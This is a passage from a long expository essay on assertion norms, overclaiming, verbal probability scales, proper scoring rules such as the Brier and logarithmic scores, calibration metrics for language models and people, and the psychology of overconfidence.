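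The reasonable-belief rule seems to permit the assertion, since a belief with those odds appears reasonable. *Lotteries, Knowledge, and Irrelevant Alternatives* (McKinnon, 2013) explains the oddity by distinguishing relevant from irrelevant alternatives. People hold a ticket because it might win, so that possibility is relevant, whereas theft is irrelevant to most conversations about a parked car.

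Mandelkern and Dorst question whether the assertion is always odd. In their example, Miriam has bought one of 2,000 lottery tickets instead of saving for retirement, and her friend Lucy tells her, "You're not going to win the lottery!" This sounds reasonable, although Lucy is no better informed than DeRose's ticket-holder and the odds are less extreme. The purpose of the conversation seems to make the difference, since Lucy is giving financial advice. If these judgements are right, a flat assertion can be proper at a credence of 0.55 and improper at 0.99999995, so no minimum credence separates proper assertions from improper ones.

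The other test case comes from the philosopher G. E. Moore, who noticed that it is absurd to say "It is raining, but I don't know that it is", even though the sentence could be true. The knowledge rule explains the absurdity. To know the whole sentence, the speaker would have to know both halves. But if the speaker knows that it is raining, the second half is false, and nobody can know something false. So nobody can assert the sentence without breaking the rule. The certainty rule gives the same result, because on Beddor's account whatever is certain is also known.

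The two weaker rules have more trouble with such sentences, because someone who has seen a reliable forecast but has not looked outside may have good reason to believe both halves. Mandelkern and Dorst answer that sentences of this kind are a poor guide to the rule for assertion. "It's raining, but I wouldn't bet my life on it" also sounds wrong, and it would be ridiculous to conclude that people may assert only what they would bet their lives on. They also describe a game-show contestant who admits not knowing when the Seven Years' War began. When the host insists on a guess, the contestant can properly say "The war started in 1760" (it started in 1756), but still can't say "The war started in 1760, but I don't know whether it did."

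Mandelkern and Dorst suggest that speakers must act as if they are absolutely certain of a statement while making it, but can admit doubts before or afterwards. They concede that they do not know why people would follow such a convention. A defender of the knowledge rule can reply that the host openly suspended the rule by asking for a guess. That is plausible, but it means that readers can take an unhedged statement as a claim to knowledge only when nobody has lowered the standard, and someone who reads it later may not know whether anybody did.

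### What ordinary speakers accept

Philosophers mostly test these rules against their own sense of what sounds right. *Norms of assertion in the United States, Germany, and Japan* (Kneer, 2021) surveyed 1,091 people instead. In one experiment, Bob has good reason to believe that his colleague Jill drives an American car. Some participants read that she still does, and others that she has switched to a German one, which makes Bob's belief false. Even in the false version, 80% of American participants, 75% of German participants and 83% of Japanese participants answered that Bob should say she drives an American car.

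In the other experiment, a traveller asks Carlos which gate the flight to Paris leaves from, and he tells her gate 24. At least 96% of participants in each country approved of his answer when he had found the flight on the departure list, compared with between 2% and 12% when he had only a hunch. Kneer concludes that people expect speakers to have good reasons for what they say, but do not require them to know it, or even to be right.

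Not all experiments agree. Turri, in *Knowledge and the Norm of Assertion*, reports a direct test that the knowledge rule passed "with flying colors". As Williamson would predict, participants who approve of Bob's false statement may be excusing him rather than judging that he met the standard. More people in Kneer's experiment also approved of the statement when it was true. The airport experiment is stronger evidence, because it shows that a hunch is not enough when a stranger has a plane to catch. But Mandelkern and Dorst could accept this result, since they expect the standard to rise when a mistake would have serious consequences. Neither experiment included a casual question such as what John will bring for dinner.

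### Which statements count as overclaims

Overclaiming means reporting more confidence than one holds, so the number of overclaims an observer finds depends on the rule they use to decide what an unhedged sentence reports. The table shows which of three speakers would be overclaiming under each rule. Lucy's credence that Miriam will lose is 0.9995, but she does not think she knows it. Bob thinks he knows what Jill drives.

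| What a flat assertion conveys | Liam: "He'll bring Indian" (0.55) | Lucy: "You're not going to win" (0.9995) | Bob: "Jill drives an American car" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty | Overclaims | Overclaims | Overclaims unless he is certain |
| Knowledge | Overclaims | Overclaims | Does not |
| Reasonable belief | Probably overclaims | Does not | Does not |
| Best guess | Does not | Does not | Does not |

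If a flat sentence conveys complete certainty, Liam overclaims by 0.45 and Lucy by only 0.0005. The knowledge rule gives no such figures, because there is no agreed level of credence that knowledge requires. A speaker can also break the knowledge rule without overclaiming. If Jill has changed cars, Bob asserted something he did not know, but he was as confident as he sounded.

Lackey's teacher is the reverse case. Suppose the evidence supports a credence of 0.99 in evolution, the teacher's own credence is 0.1, and her pupils take her to be 0.99 sure. She overclaims by 0.89 but does not overstate, because the confidence she conveys matches the evidence. Overclaiming does the most harm when listeners want the speaker's own judgement, but these pupils want to learn what the evidence shows.

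An observer who counts every false flat assertion as a false claim of certainty is applying the strictest rule, perhaps without noticing. It is safer to establish first what the speaker and the audience took a flat statement to mean. An explicit "I am certain" requires less interpretation because the speaker has stated a level of confidence, although people can use even "certain" loosely in everyday speech.

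### From words to numbers

Sherman Kent, who ran the Central Intelligence Agency's Office of National Estimates, tried to prevent misunderstandings of probability words by defining them in advance. In *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), he recalled a 1951 intelligence estimate which warned that an attack on Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility". When a State Department official asked what the phrase meant, Kent said he put the odds at about 65/35 in favour of an attack. The official was startled, because he and his colleagues had taken it to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the people who had approved the wording with him what odds they had in mind, and their answers ranged from 20/80 to 80/20.

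Kent proposed a fixed scale, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, later adopted its own. The table below compares Kent's terms with the nearest terms in the IPCC's 2010 guidance.

| Kent's term | Probability | IPCC term | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty | 100% | Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Almost certain | 87–99% | Very likely | 90–100% |
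| Probable | 63–87% | Likely | 66–100% |
| Chances about even | 40–60% | About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Probably not | 20–40% | Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Almost certainly not | 2–12% | Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Impossibility | 0% | Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

Kent's ranges hardly overlap, but they leave gaps, so an analyst who puts a probability at 15% has no term for it. The IPCC's ranges are nested. "Likely" covers everything that "very likely" does, so an author who is 95% sure and writes "likely" has said nothing false but has told readers less than they could have. The IPCC also has a separate set of terms, from "very low confidence" to "very high confidence", for the quality of the evidence and the agreement among experts. Authors can therefore report the probability separately from something like what Keynes called the weight of the evidence.

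Each word stands for a range, so an observer can be sure that a speaker has overclaimed only when the speaker's credence is below the bottom of that range. On Kent's scale, someone who is 70% sure and says "probable" has not overclaimed, even if the listener took the word to mean 85%.

The larger problem is that readers don't follow the scales. Andrew and Michael Mauboussin (2018), in *If You Say Something Is "Likely," How Likely Do People Think It Is?*, collected about 1,700 responses to an online survey. Most answers for the phrase "real possibility" fell between about 20% and 80%, the same spread that Kent had found among his colleagues. Budescu, Por and colleagues (2014), in *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, gave sentences from IPCC reports to people in 24 countries, in 17 languages. Readers generally took the terms to mean probabilities closer to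 50% than the IPCC intended. They came closer to the official meanings when the sentence gave the numerical range beside the word.

A reader who takes "very likely" to mean 70% will underestimate the confidence of an author who used the term correctly under the official scale. An observer who accuses a speaker of overclaiming therefore has to decide whether the reported confidence is what the scale assigns to the word or what the actual audience understands by it.

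### When "certain" sounds less sure

Scales of this kind put "certain" or a similar word at the top, but they usually have no place for sentences that do not mention confidence. Teigen and Juanchich (2024), in *Do claims about certainty make estimates less certain?*, compared such sentences with explicit claims of certainty in nine studies with 2,784 participants. In the simplest study, two men in a pub estimate driving distances from their town. Alfred simply says that one place is 50 miles away. Bruno says, "I am certain that" another place is 50 miles away. Asked which speaker seemed more confident, 58% of participants chose Alfred, as did 58% in a second, larger study.

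Participants in a later study read only one version of each statement and rated whether it needed checking. For plain statements such as "Jack owns two cars", 65% of ratings were on the side of not checking. When the statement contained a word such as "surely" or "certainly", that share fell to 43%.

Mentioning certainty can also suggest that the speaker is guessing. In one scenario, a noise wakes a couple at night and one of them asks the time. When the answer was "It is three o'clock", 70% of participants believed the speaker had looked at a clock, compared with only 28% when the answer was "I am certain it is three o'clock". This inference may well be sound. When Teigen and Juanchich asked 25 students to play the speaker, 20 chose the plain sentence when they had a watch, and 19 chose "I am certain" when they had none. People seldom say they are certain of something nobody doubts, so the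 phrase can alert listeners to a possible disagreement.

Whether claiming certainty increases trust depends on the wording and the subject. When a climate scientist said "It is certain" that the sea would rise by 50 cm along one coast, and another scientist made the same forecast plainly for a different coast, 212 of 323 participants trusted the "certain" forecast more. When the scientist said "I am certain" instead, only 124 of 299 participants in a new sample did. "It is certain" suggests that the facts establish the claim, whereas "I am certain" draws attention to one person's opinion. "It is certain" worked best in forecasts by experts, perhaps because listeners do not assume that the future is certain.

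Teigen and Juanchich also found that "certain" can change what a number means. When Henry had made five errors in a test, people judged "Henry made four errors" to be less correct than "It is certain that Henry made four errors", because many read the latter as "at least four". Adding "certain" did not make estimates that were too high seem more correct. In a problem where a rescue plan would save 200 of 600 people, only 9% of those who chose the plan in the plain version expected it to save anywhere from 200 to 600, compared with 39% when "it is certain that" came before the number. An observer should check whether the speaker meant an exact figure or a minimum before counting a false estimate as a mistaken claim of certainty.

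These results do not show that a speaker who says "I am certain" is expressing low confidence. Most of the studies asked which statement people trusted or would check, and a listener can recognize that a speaker is completely sure without believing the claim. The pub question comes closer to measuring reported confidence, but a 58% majority is modest. Participants in the sea-level study also estimated the probability that each forecast implied. On average, they gave "it is certain" a higher probability (90%) than the plain forecast (84%), though still well short of 100%.

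The results undermine any scale that automatically ranks plain statements below "certain". The IPCC's guidance allows authors to state a finding without a qualifier when the evidence is overwhelming, which in effect ranks the plain statement above "virtually certain". But Liam's guess about dinner was also a plain statement, and he was only 55% sure. Neither a scale nor a program that measures how assertive a text sounds can rank a plain statement without information about the question it answered and what the audience expected.

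## Scoring a record of stated probabilities

Once a speaker has given probabilities as numbers, or agreed on the numbers that certain words stand for, an observer can check which statements are true and draw a calibration curve. A scoring formula reduces the record to one number, so the observer can compare agents or follow one agent over time.

Before computing a score, the observer has to define what would make each statement true, preferably while the answer is still unknown, and decide how to treat questions that an agent won't answer. In *Confidence Bench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested 15 language models on 200 four-option questions and counted each refusal as a random guess made with 25% confidence. Leaving refusals out would have made the models that refuse most often on hard questions look better than they should.

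### The Brier score

The most common score comes from Glenn Brier, a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) complained that forecasters could improve their scores by stating forecasts they didn't believe, because it is often easier to predict how a forecast will affect a score than to predict the weather. He wanted a score that gave forecasters no reason to state anything but what they believed.

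If an agent gives a statement a probability of q, the Brier score is (1 − q)² if the statement is true and q² if it is false. The score for a record is the average over all its statements. Lower scores are better. A score of 0 is perfect, and 1 means that the agent was certain and wrong every time.

Suppose an agent answers ten yes-or-no questions, gets seven right, and says "90 percent" each time. The penalty is 0.1² = 0.01 for each right answer and 0.9² = 0.81 for each wrong one, so the score, which is the average penalty, is (7 × 0.01 + 3 × 0.81) / 10 = 0.25. With the same ten answers, the agent would have scored 0.21 by saying "70 percent" throughout and 0.30 by saying "100 percent". Saying "50 percent" throughout, which claims no knowledge of the answers, would have scored 0.25, the same as the overconfident record.

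The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that agents get the best score they can expect by reporting the credence they hold. If an agent has a credence of p and states q, the score it expects is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The agent's choice of q affects only the last term, which is zero when q = p and positive otherwise. In the example, seven answers in ten are right, so the score is 0.21 plus the squared difference between the stated probability and 0.7. Stated probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5 tie because both are 0.2 away from 0.7.

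Some reasonable-looking scores are not proper. Suppose the penalty for stating a probability q were its distance from the truth, 1 − q if the statement is true and q if it is false. An agent with a credence of 0.7 would expect a penalty of 0.42 for stating 0.7 and only 0.30 for claiming certainty, so the score would encourage overclaiming. Yates lists the quadratic rule (the family to which the Brier score belongs), the logarithmic rule and the spherical rule as the proper ones in common use.

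Brier's original version adds up the squared errors for every possible outcome, so it runs from 0 to 2 and gives twice the modern figure when there are two outcomes. Some papers still use that scale, including *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (2026). Brier illustrated it with ten real forecasts of rain, and it rained on three of the ten occasions. The forecasts scored 0.19, or 0.095 on the modern scale. A forecaster with no skill who said "30 percent" every time would have scored 0.42, or 0.21 on the modern scale.

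### The logarithmic score

The logarithmic score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the agent gave to the actual outcome, which is −ln q for a true statement and −ln(1 − q) for a false one. It is also proper, but it penalizes extreme confidence much more heavily when the agent is wrong. The table gives both scores for the ten answers, seven of which were right.

| Probability stated throughout | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
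|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.61 |
| 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.76 |
| 0.99 | 0.29 | 1.39 |
| 1.0 | 0.30 | Infinite |

Under the logarithmic score, the penalty for a false statement is 4.6 at 99 percent confidence and 6.9 at 99.9 percent. At 100 percent the penalty is infinite, so a single false statement makes the average infinite, however many later statements are true. Under the Brier score, the penalty for a single statement is at most 1.

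The logarithmic score is attractive in theory because it is closely connected to Bayes' theorem. Its total over a record shows how probable the agent's numbers made the actual sequence of right and wrong answers. In the example, saying "50 percent" ten times made the sequence about twice as probable as saying "90 percent" ten times did, so the 0.9 record scores worse. But people often say "100 percent" when they mean "99.5", and if even one of those answers is wrong, a careful forecaster gets the same infinite penalty as a reckless one. The Brier score is therefore more useful for comparing people who round up.

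### Calibration, resolution and the base rate

A Brier score of 0.21 does not show what an agent did well or badly. The meteorologist Allan Murphy split the score into three parts, which Lichtenstein and colleagues set out in their review:

Brier score = base-rate uncertainty + calibration error − resolution

The base rate, b, is the proportion of all the statements that are true. The uncertainty is b(1 − b), which is highest, at 0.25, when half the statements are true. The calibration error is the squared difference between each group's stated probability and the proportion true in that group, averaged over all the statements. Resolution is the average squared difference between each group's proportion true and the base rate. It is high when an agent's groups differ widely in the proportion true.

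The invented record of 150 answers from the discussion of calibration curves shows how the parts combine. The agent gave 50 answers at each of 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0, and was right on 60%, 70% and 84% of them. Overall, 71.3% were right. The score is

0.2045 + 0.0119 − 0.0097 = 0.2067

An agent that said "71.3 percent" every time would have scored 0.2045. It would have been perfectly calibrated with no resolution, yet it would have scored better than an agent that could partly tell its good answers from its bad ones. The second agent scored worse because its stated probabilities were too high. If it had said 60, 70 and 84 percent, it would have scored 0.1948, better than the first agent.

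In a longer series of real forecasts, Brier also found that forecasters could tell wet days from dry ones but gave probabilities of rain that were too high. It rained after 7 percent of the forecasts that put the chance of rain below 20 percent, and after half of those that put it at 80 percent or more.

Foster and Hart (2023), in *Calibeating*, give an extreme case in which rain falls every other day. One forecaster says 100% before each wet day and 0% before each dry day, while another always says 50%. Both are calibrated, but their Brier scores are 0 and 0.25. A third, who says 75% before wet days and 25% before dry ones, is badly calibrated but scores 0.0625, far better than the one who always says 50%. Foster and Hart also show that a listener can correct such forecasts as they arrive by replacing each one with the frequency of rain on earlier days that had the same forecast. In the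 long run, this lowers the Brier score by at least the calibration error, without losing the information in how the forecaster sorted the days.

The uncertainty term makes scores from different sets of questions hard to compare. In a desert where it rains on one day in a hundred, a forecaster who always says "1 percent" scores 0.0099 using only the base rate. NOAA, the US weather and ocean agency, therefore advises against comparing Brier scores across samples. It recommends a skill score, which is the proportion by which a forecaster improves on a standard forecast such as the base rate. Brier's ten forecasts had a skill of 1 − 0.19/0.42, or about 55%. The record of 150 answers has a skill of about −1%.

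The problem also arises when agents answer the same questions but choose their own answers, because the base rate is then each agent's accuracy. On a four-option question, someone who guesses at random and says "25%" has an expected Brier score of 0.1875. ffrench-Constant and colleagues use this figure as a baseline, and five of their 15 models did worse. But an agent that is right half the time and says "50%" scores 0.25, which is also worse than the baseline, even though it knows more than the guesser and is just as well calibrated. Scoring worse than the baseline therefore does not by itself show poor calibration. Brier's original method avoids this problem if the agent gives a probability for every option. On its 0-to-2 scale, the guesser scores 0.75, and the better-informed agent scores 0.67 if it spreads its remaining 50% evenly over the other three options.

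### Discrimination

Because a constant forecast can be perfectly calibrated, a report on calibration also needs a measure of discrimination. The usual one is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer had a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. A value of 1 means every right answer ranks above every wrong one, and 0.5 means the confidence levels carry no information about which answers are right.

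The record of 150 answers has 107 right and 43 wrong, which make 4,601 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has the higher confidence in 2,170 pairs, and the two tie in 1,461. Ties count as half, so AUROC is (2,170 + 730.5) / 4,601, or 0.63. The agent that always says "71.3 percent" ties on every pair and gets 0.5. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) and *CALIBER* (2026) both report AUROC alongside calibration for this reason.

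AUROC cannot replace a measure of calibration, because it depends only on the order of the confidence levels. As Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, an agent that raises every number by the same amount keeps the same AUROC. They consider AUROC less useful than calibration for deciding whether to rely on a system, but that depends on the decision. A patient deciding whether to have an operation needs a calibrated probability. A good ranking is more useful to an editor who has time to check only the ten claims in an article that are most likely to be wrong.

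### Expected calibration error

Researchers who test language models often report expected calibration error (ECE). They group the answers as for a calibration curve, commonly into ten or fifteen bins of equal width. For each bin, they take the absolute difference between the average confidence and the proportion right, and then average these differences, weighting each bin by its number of answers:

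ECE = Σ (answers in bin / all answers) × |proportion right − average confidence|

For the 150 answers, the differences are 0, 0.10 and 0.16, so the ECE is 0.087. The calculation needs only a confidence level and a verdict for each answer, but Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results in the reports on nine recent model releases, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

ECE is easy to interpret. An ECE of 0.087 means that stated confidence differs from the proportion of correct answers by 8.7 percentage points on average. However, ECE is not a proper score. An agent that knows it is 95% likely to be right on half the questions and 55% likely on the rest can say "75 percent" every time and expect an ECE close to zero. ECE also uses absolute differences, which don't show whether confidence was too high or too low, so ffrench-Constant and colleagues add a signed measure, average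 confidence minus accuracy, which is positive when an agent is overconfident on average.

The choice of bins can greatly change the ECE. Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, consider two equally common cases, one in which the event never happens and one in which it always does. A predictor that says 0.5 for both has an ECE of 0. If it instead says 0.499 for the first and 0.501 for the second, ten equal bins put the two cases in separate bins and give an ECE of 0.499. With fifteen equal bins, both cases fall in the middle bin, their errors cancel, and the ECE is 0. Gopalan and Hu recommend measures such as smooth calibration error, which change only slightly when the predictions change slightly.

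Overconfidence and underconfidence can cancel out even within a narrow bin. Suppose a diagnostic program states 80% confidence for each of 1,000 patients and is right about 800 of them. It could be right about 738 of the 900 patients with a common medical history (82%) but only 62 of the 100 with a rare one (62%). Every answer has the same stated confidence, so no choice of bins will separate the two groups. Finding these errors requires checking calibration separately for each kind of patient.

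Small samples push ECE up. If a perfectly calibrated agent gives ten answers at 0.7, the proportion correct will differ from 0.7 by 0.11 on average, compared with about 0.01 for a thousand answers. ECE counts differences in either direction as error, so they don't cancel out across bins. Equal-width bins make this worse by leaving some bins almost empty, so *Walking Through Uncertainty* (2026) uses bins with roughly equal numbers of answers.

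Bins with equal numbers of answers can also produce a false error when an agent uses only a few round numbers. Suppose it says "90 percent" a hundred times and is right ninety times. If the method splits these answers into two bins of fifty, with 48 right in one and 42 in the other, it reports an error of 0.06, although the stated confidence matches the accuracy exactly. Grouping answers by the exact number stated avoids this. But a record with only two or three distinct numbers still shows little about the rest of the scale. In *Confidence Bench*, nearly all the confidence levels that Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite stated were either close to 25 percent or between 80 and 100 percent.

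Different measures can rank the same agents differently. The table shows three of the models that ffrench-Constant and colleagues tested, and a human volunteer who had internet access and one minute per question. The last column gives the Brier score each would have received by stating its overall accuracy as its confidence on every question.

| Agent | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Brier score for a constant forecast |
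|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.069 | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.086 | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.053 | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| GPT-5 Low | 74.9% | 0.078 | 0.141 | 0.188 |

ffrench-Constant and colleagues describe a lower Brier score as better calibration, but Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview has a lower Brier score than GPT-5 Low and a higher ECE. Its good score owes much to its accuracy. Its confidence levels improved on a constant forecast by about 28%, whereas the volunteer's improved on one by about half. The gaps at the top are too small to establish an order, since Gemini's Brier score varied between runs with a standard deviation of 0.012, and there was only one volunteer.

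### Sincere but unwarranted confidence

A proper score encourages agents to report the confidence they hold, whether or not their evidence supports it, because p in the formula for the expected score is the agent's own credence. A mechanic who is certain that the battery is dead expects a score of 0 for saying "100 percent" and a worse score for saying anything else. If only seven in ten such batteries are dead, the mechanic's score will average about 0.30 over many cars, but the mechanic had no reason beforehand to say "70 percent".

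A proper score therefore removes one motive for overclaiming, but only for agents who care about the score, and a mechanic who wins customers by sounding sure may not. It does not by itself reduce overconfidence, though repeated scoring can if the agent learns from the results. This is one reason researchers use proper scores as training rewards for language models.

### Calibration without knowledge

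Forecasters can be well calibrated in the long run without knowing anything about the subject. This conclusion grew out of work on a theorem by Dawid. He proved that forecasters whose probabilities are coherent, meaning that they obey the laws of probability, must be certain that they will be well calibrated in the long run, provided that they learn each outcome before making the next forecast. They can still turn out to be miscalibrated, but their certainty commits them to dismissing any evidence of it, however strong. Dawid saw this as a difficulty for the theory of coherence, since no realistic forecaster has that much faith in their own calibration.

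The result is weaker without feedback. *A Subjectivist View of Calibration* (Kadane and Lichtenstein, 1982) shows that forecasters who get no feedback on a set of interchangeable events expect to be calibrated only if they regard the events as independent. For instance, someone who takes all their answers from one half-remembered atlas should expect many of them to be right or wrong together.

Dawid wondered whether any coherent set of probabilities could be calibrated whatever happened. Oakes (1985), in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, proved that none could, by describing a world in which the chance of rain depends on the forecast and so differs from it. In a simple version, it rains when the forecast chance of rain is below 50 percent and stays dry otherwise. A coherent forecaster can therefore be badly calibrated, which matters for whether poor calibration is a sign of irrationality.

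*Asymptotic Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 1998) gets round this by letting forecasters choose each number partly at random. As long as each day's weather does not depend on that day's random draw, there is a procedure that almost surely achieves calibration on any sequence of weather. It uses only past forecasts and outcomes, so it requires no meteorology.

In *Calibration*, Foster and Vohra (2011) sketch a proof that treats forecasting as a game in which nature tries to make the forecaster's calibration error large. If nature had to announce its strategy first, including any random element, the forecaster could calculate the chance of rain each day, round it to the nearest permitted number, and be nearly calibrated. By the minimax theorem, the forecaster therefore has a randomised strategy that keeps the calibration error just as small without knowing how nature chooses the weather.

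A forecaster who knows nothing can also reliably pass a stricter test, as long as the test gives a verdict after a fixed number of days and reliably passes anyone who knows the true probabilities. Foster and Vohra describe this result, a theorem of Alvaro Sandroni's. Passing without knowing the probabilities may, however, require an impractical amount of computation.

Foster and Hart conclude that expertise should be judged by the Brier score, which no trick can bring down to zero. If the weather is as random as a fair coin, nobody can expect to score below 0.25. But Foster and Vohra regard proper scores such as this one as good for comparing two forecasters, not for validating a single one, because 0.21 may be superb in an unpredictable climate and poor in a predictable one.

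The randomised procedure is a minor threat in practice because it needs an outcome after every forecast, so an agent that answers a list of unrelated questions before seeing any results cannot use it. Stating one's usual accuracy every time is much easier than using that procedure. An agent that knows the subject may also have a reason to be vague. *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion* (2024) shows that an informed adviser who wants to influence a listener can pass a calibration test with either truthful forecasts or deliberately coarse ones.

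### Accuracy and the laws of probability

Philosophers use the same scores to argue for probabilism, the view that a person's credences should obey the laws of probability. James Joyce gave the first well-known argument of this kind in 1998. Pettigrew (2013) explains in *A New Epistemic Utility Argument for the Principal Principle* that Joyce assumed a credence is better the closer it is to the maximum if the proposition is true, or to the minimum if it is false.

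Suppose someone has a credence of 0.8 that it will rain and 0.4 that it will not. These add up to 1.2, which breaks the laws of probability. If it rains, the squared errors total 0.2² + 0.4² = 0.20, and if it stays dry they total 0.8² + 0.6² = 1.00. Credences of 0.7 and 0.3 would give lower totals in both cases, 0.18 and 0.98. Under the Brier score, a set of credences can be improved on in every outcome if, and only if, it breaks the laws of probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Probabilism* completes the argument for obeying those laws with the principle that credences are irrational if some alternative would do better however the world turns out.

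The argument depends on the choice of score. If inaccuracy is the plain distance from the truth, the penalty if it rains and the penalty if it stays dry add up to 2 for any pair of credences. No pair can then beat another in both cases, so the objection to 0.8 and 0.4 fails. Pettigrew at one stage added a symmetry condition that left the Brier score as the only acceptable measure, but Joyce rejected the condition as unnecessary. Most such arguments now assume a strictly proper score, under which anyone whose credences obey the laws of probability expects them to score better than any others. A sceptic can reply that this assumption favours such credences from the start.

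If the argument works, it shows only that a person's credences should fit together. A mechanic whose records support 0.7 can be 0.99 sure that the battery is dead without violating the laws of probability, as long as he is 0.01 sure that it is not. Pettigrew uses similar reasoning to support the Principal Principle, which says roughly that people who know the objective chance of an event should adopt it as their credence.

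## When poor calibration shows overconfidence and when it does not

Dorst (2020), in *Overconfidence in Overconfidence*, asked several dozen people whether Rome or Madrid has more people, whether the printing press or Machiavelli's *The Prince* came first, and whether an American football field or a home-run lap is longer. Their average confidence was 64%, but only 44% of their answers were right. Psychologists have found gaps like this on many kinds of tests and call the pattern the overconfidence effect. Writers have blamed it for market crashes, political polarization and wars.

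The people in this survey did slightly worse than they would have by tossing coins. They may have been surer than their evidence allowed, but the questions may also have been misleading. Psychologists also use "overconfidence" for several errors, so it matters which one a researcher means.

### Three things called overconfidence

Moore and Healy (2008), in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, distinguish overestimation, overplacement and overprecision. Overestimation is thinking you did better than you did, as when a student believes she got five quiz questions right but got three. Overplacement is rating yourself too highly relative to other people. Overprecision is being too sure that a belief is accurate, whether or not the belief is flattering. If 100 students are each at least 90% sure that they scored below five out of ten, and 20 scored above five, the group is overprecise even though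 its members thought they had done badly.

Most studies of overestimation ask people how confident they are in each answer. This method cannot separate overestimation from overprecision. For example, someone who is too sure that absinthe is a liqueur has both overrated their performance on that question (overestimation) and trusted a belief too much (overprecision).

Moore and Healy measured all three separately by giving 82 students 18 ten-question quizzes. Before and after each quiz, the students assigned a probability to every possible score, for themselves and for a randomly chosen earlier participant. A proper scoring rule determined what they could earn from these forecasts. The table shows the averages after each quiz, before the students saw the answers. The overplacement column accounts for how much better or worse each student actually did than the other person.

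| Quiz | Actual score | Estimated own score | Overestimation | Overplacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 8.86 | 8.64 | −0.22 | 0.48 |
| Medium | 5.92 | 5.93 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Hard | 0.71 | 1.50 | 0.79 | −1.36 |

On hard quizzes, students overestimated their own scores but underrated themselves relative to others. On easy quizzes they did the opposite. Moore and Healy explain both errors with Bayesian reasoning. The students expected to score about 5.4 before each quiz. A student who finishes a hard quiz with the impression that she got one answer right should allow for the chance that her impression is too low, so her estimate should lie between 1 and 5.4. She knows even less about how other people did, so her estimate for them should stay closer to 5.4.

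This theory does not explain overprecision, which was more persistent. Students gave about 90% probability to ranges of scores that contained the actual score only 73% of the time, and the percentage was too low at every level of difficulty.

Moore and Healy measure all three errors against the truth rather than against the person's evidence, so even overprecision isn't necessarily overconfidence in the narrow sense.

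### From being wrong to being irrational

Researchers who infer overconfidence from poor calibration use the proportion of right answers as a proxy for warranted confidence. Dorst found no study that treated warranted confidence as something to investigate.

He shows how badly the inference can fail with an urn of 60 two-headed coins and 40 two-tailed coins. Someone will draw one coin and toss it ten times. The warranted confidence that any given toss will land heads is 60%. But all ten tosses will land the same way, so a person who says "60 percent" each time is certain to be miscalibrated, despite having exactly the right confidence in every toss. If the person tossing put the coin back and drew again before each toss, about 60% of a long series would land heads, and the same answers would be well calibrated.

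A tester can also make someone who reasons perfectly look overconfident. Suppose that 80% of the claims this person is 80% sure of are true. The tester secretly removes the true ones and asks her about the rest. She answers "80 percent" each time, as her evidence warrants, and is always wrong. Dorst played a similar trick on his readers by printing false answers to his three quiz questions in a footnote, which he admitted a few pages later. A reader who trusted the footnote was sure of three falsehoods without being unreasonable.

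Dorst argues that the inference works when two conditions hold, which he calls Deference and Independence. Deference means that observers who learn that a person's evidence warrants an average confidence of 70% in a set of answers should be 70% confident in each answer. This condition fails if the observers know something the person doesn't, such as that the tester removed the true claims. Independence means that once observers know the average warranted confidence, learning that some answers are wrong should not change their confidence in the others. The urn violates Independence because one toss reveals all the rest.

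In Dorst's example, Calvin gives 50 answers with 80% confidence. An observer starts out thinking that the average confidence warranted by Calvin's evidence is equally likely to be any whole percentage from 60 to 99. That makes the chance that Calvin is substantially overconfident, meaning that his evidence warrants less than 75%, 37.5%. If both conditions hold and 35 of the 50 answers are right, the chance rises to 78%. But if the observer has also learned that answers on this test are right 10 percentage points less often than the evidence warrants, the same result lowers the chance from 37.5% to 22%, because a rational Calvin would also have got about 35 right.

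Deference depends on the disputed view that a body of evidence warrants only one level of confidence. If the same evidence can warrant a range of levels, a cautious observer need not adopt the one that is reasonable for Calvin. Dorst leaves open whether people who accept such ranges can justify inferring overconfidence from poor calibration, even in the simplest cases.

### Questions that mislead

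People can write a trick test without meaning to. Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting (1991) argue in *Probabilistic Mental Models* that people use cues when they don't know the answer to a question. Asked which of two German cities is larger, someone might choose the one with a top-league football team. Among West German cities of more than 100,000 people, this cue gave the right answer in 91% of the pairs where only one city had such a team. A person who had learned this from experience would be right to feel 91% confident in such an answer.

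Suppose a tester draws 100 such pairs at random and the cue is right for 91 of them. The tester then discards 60 of those 91 because the answers look too obvious. The cue is right for 31 of the remaining 40 pairs, or 77.5%. Someone who relies on the cue and says "91 percent" will seem overconfident by 13.5 points, but only because the tester chose an unrepresentative set of questions.

Gigerenzer and colleagues therefore predicted that overconfidence would disappear if researchers chose questions representatively from a subject people knew. They also predicted that people's estimates of how many questions they had got right in total would differ from their confidence in individual answers, because they would base the total on their past performance in quizzes rather than on facts about cities. Their two experiments confirmed both predictions.

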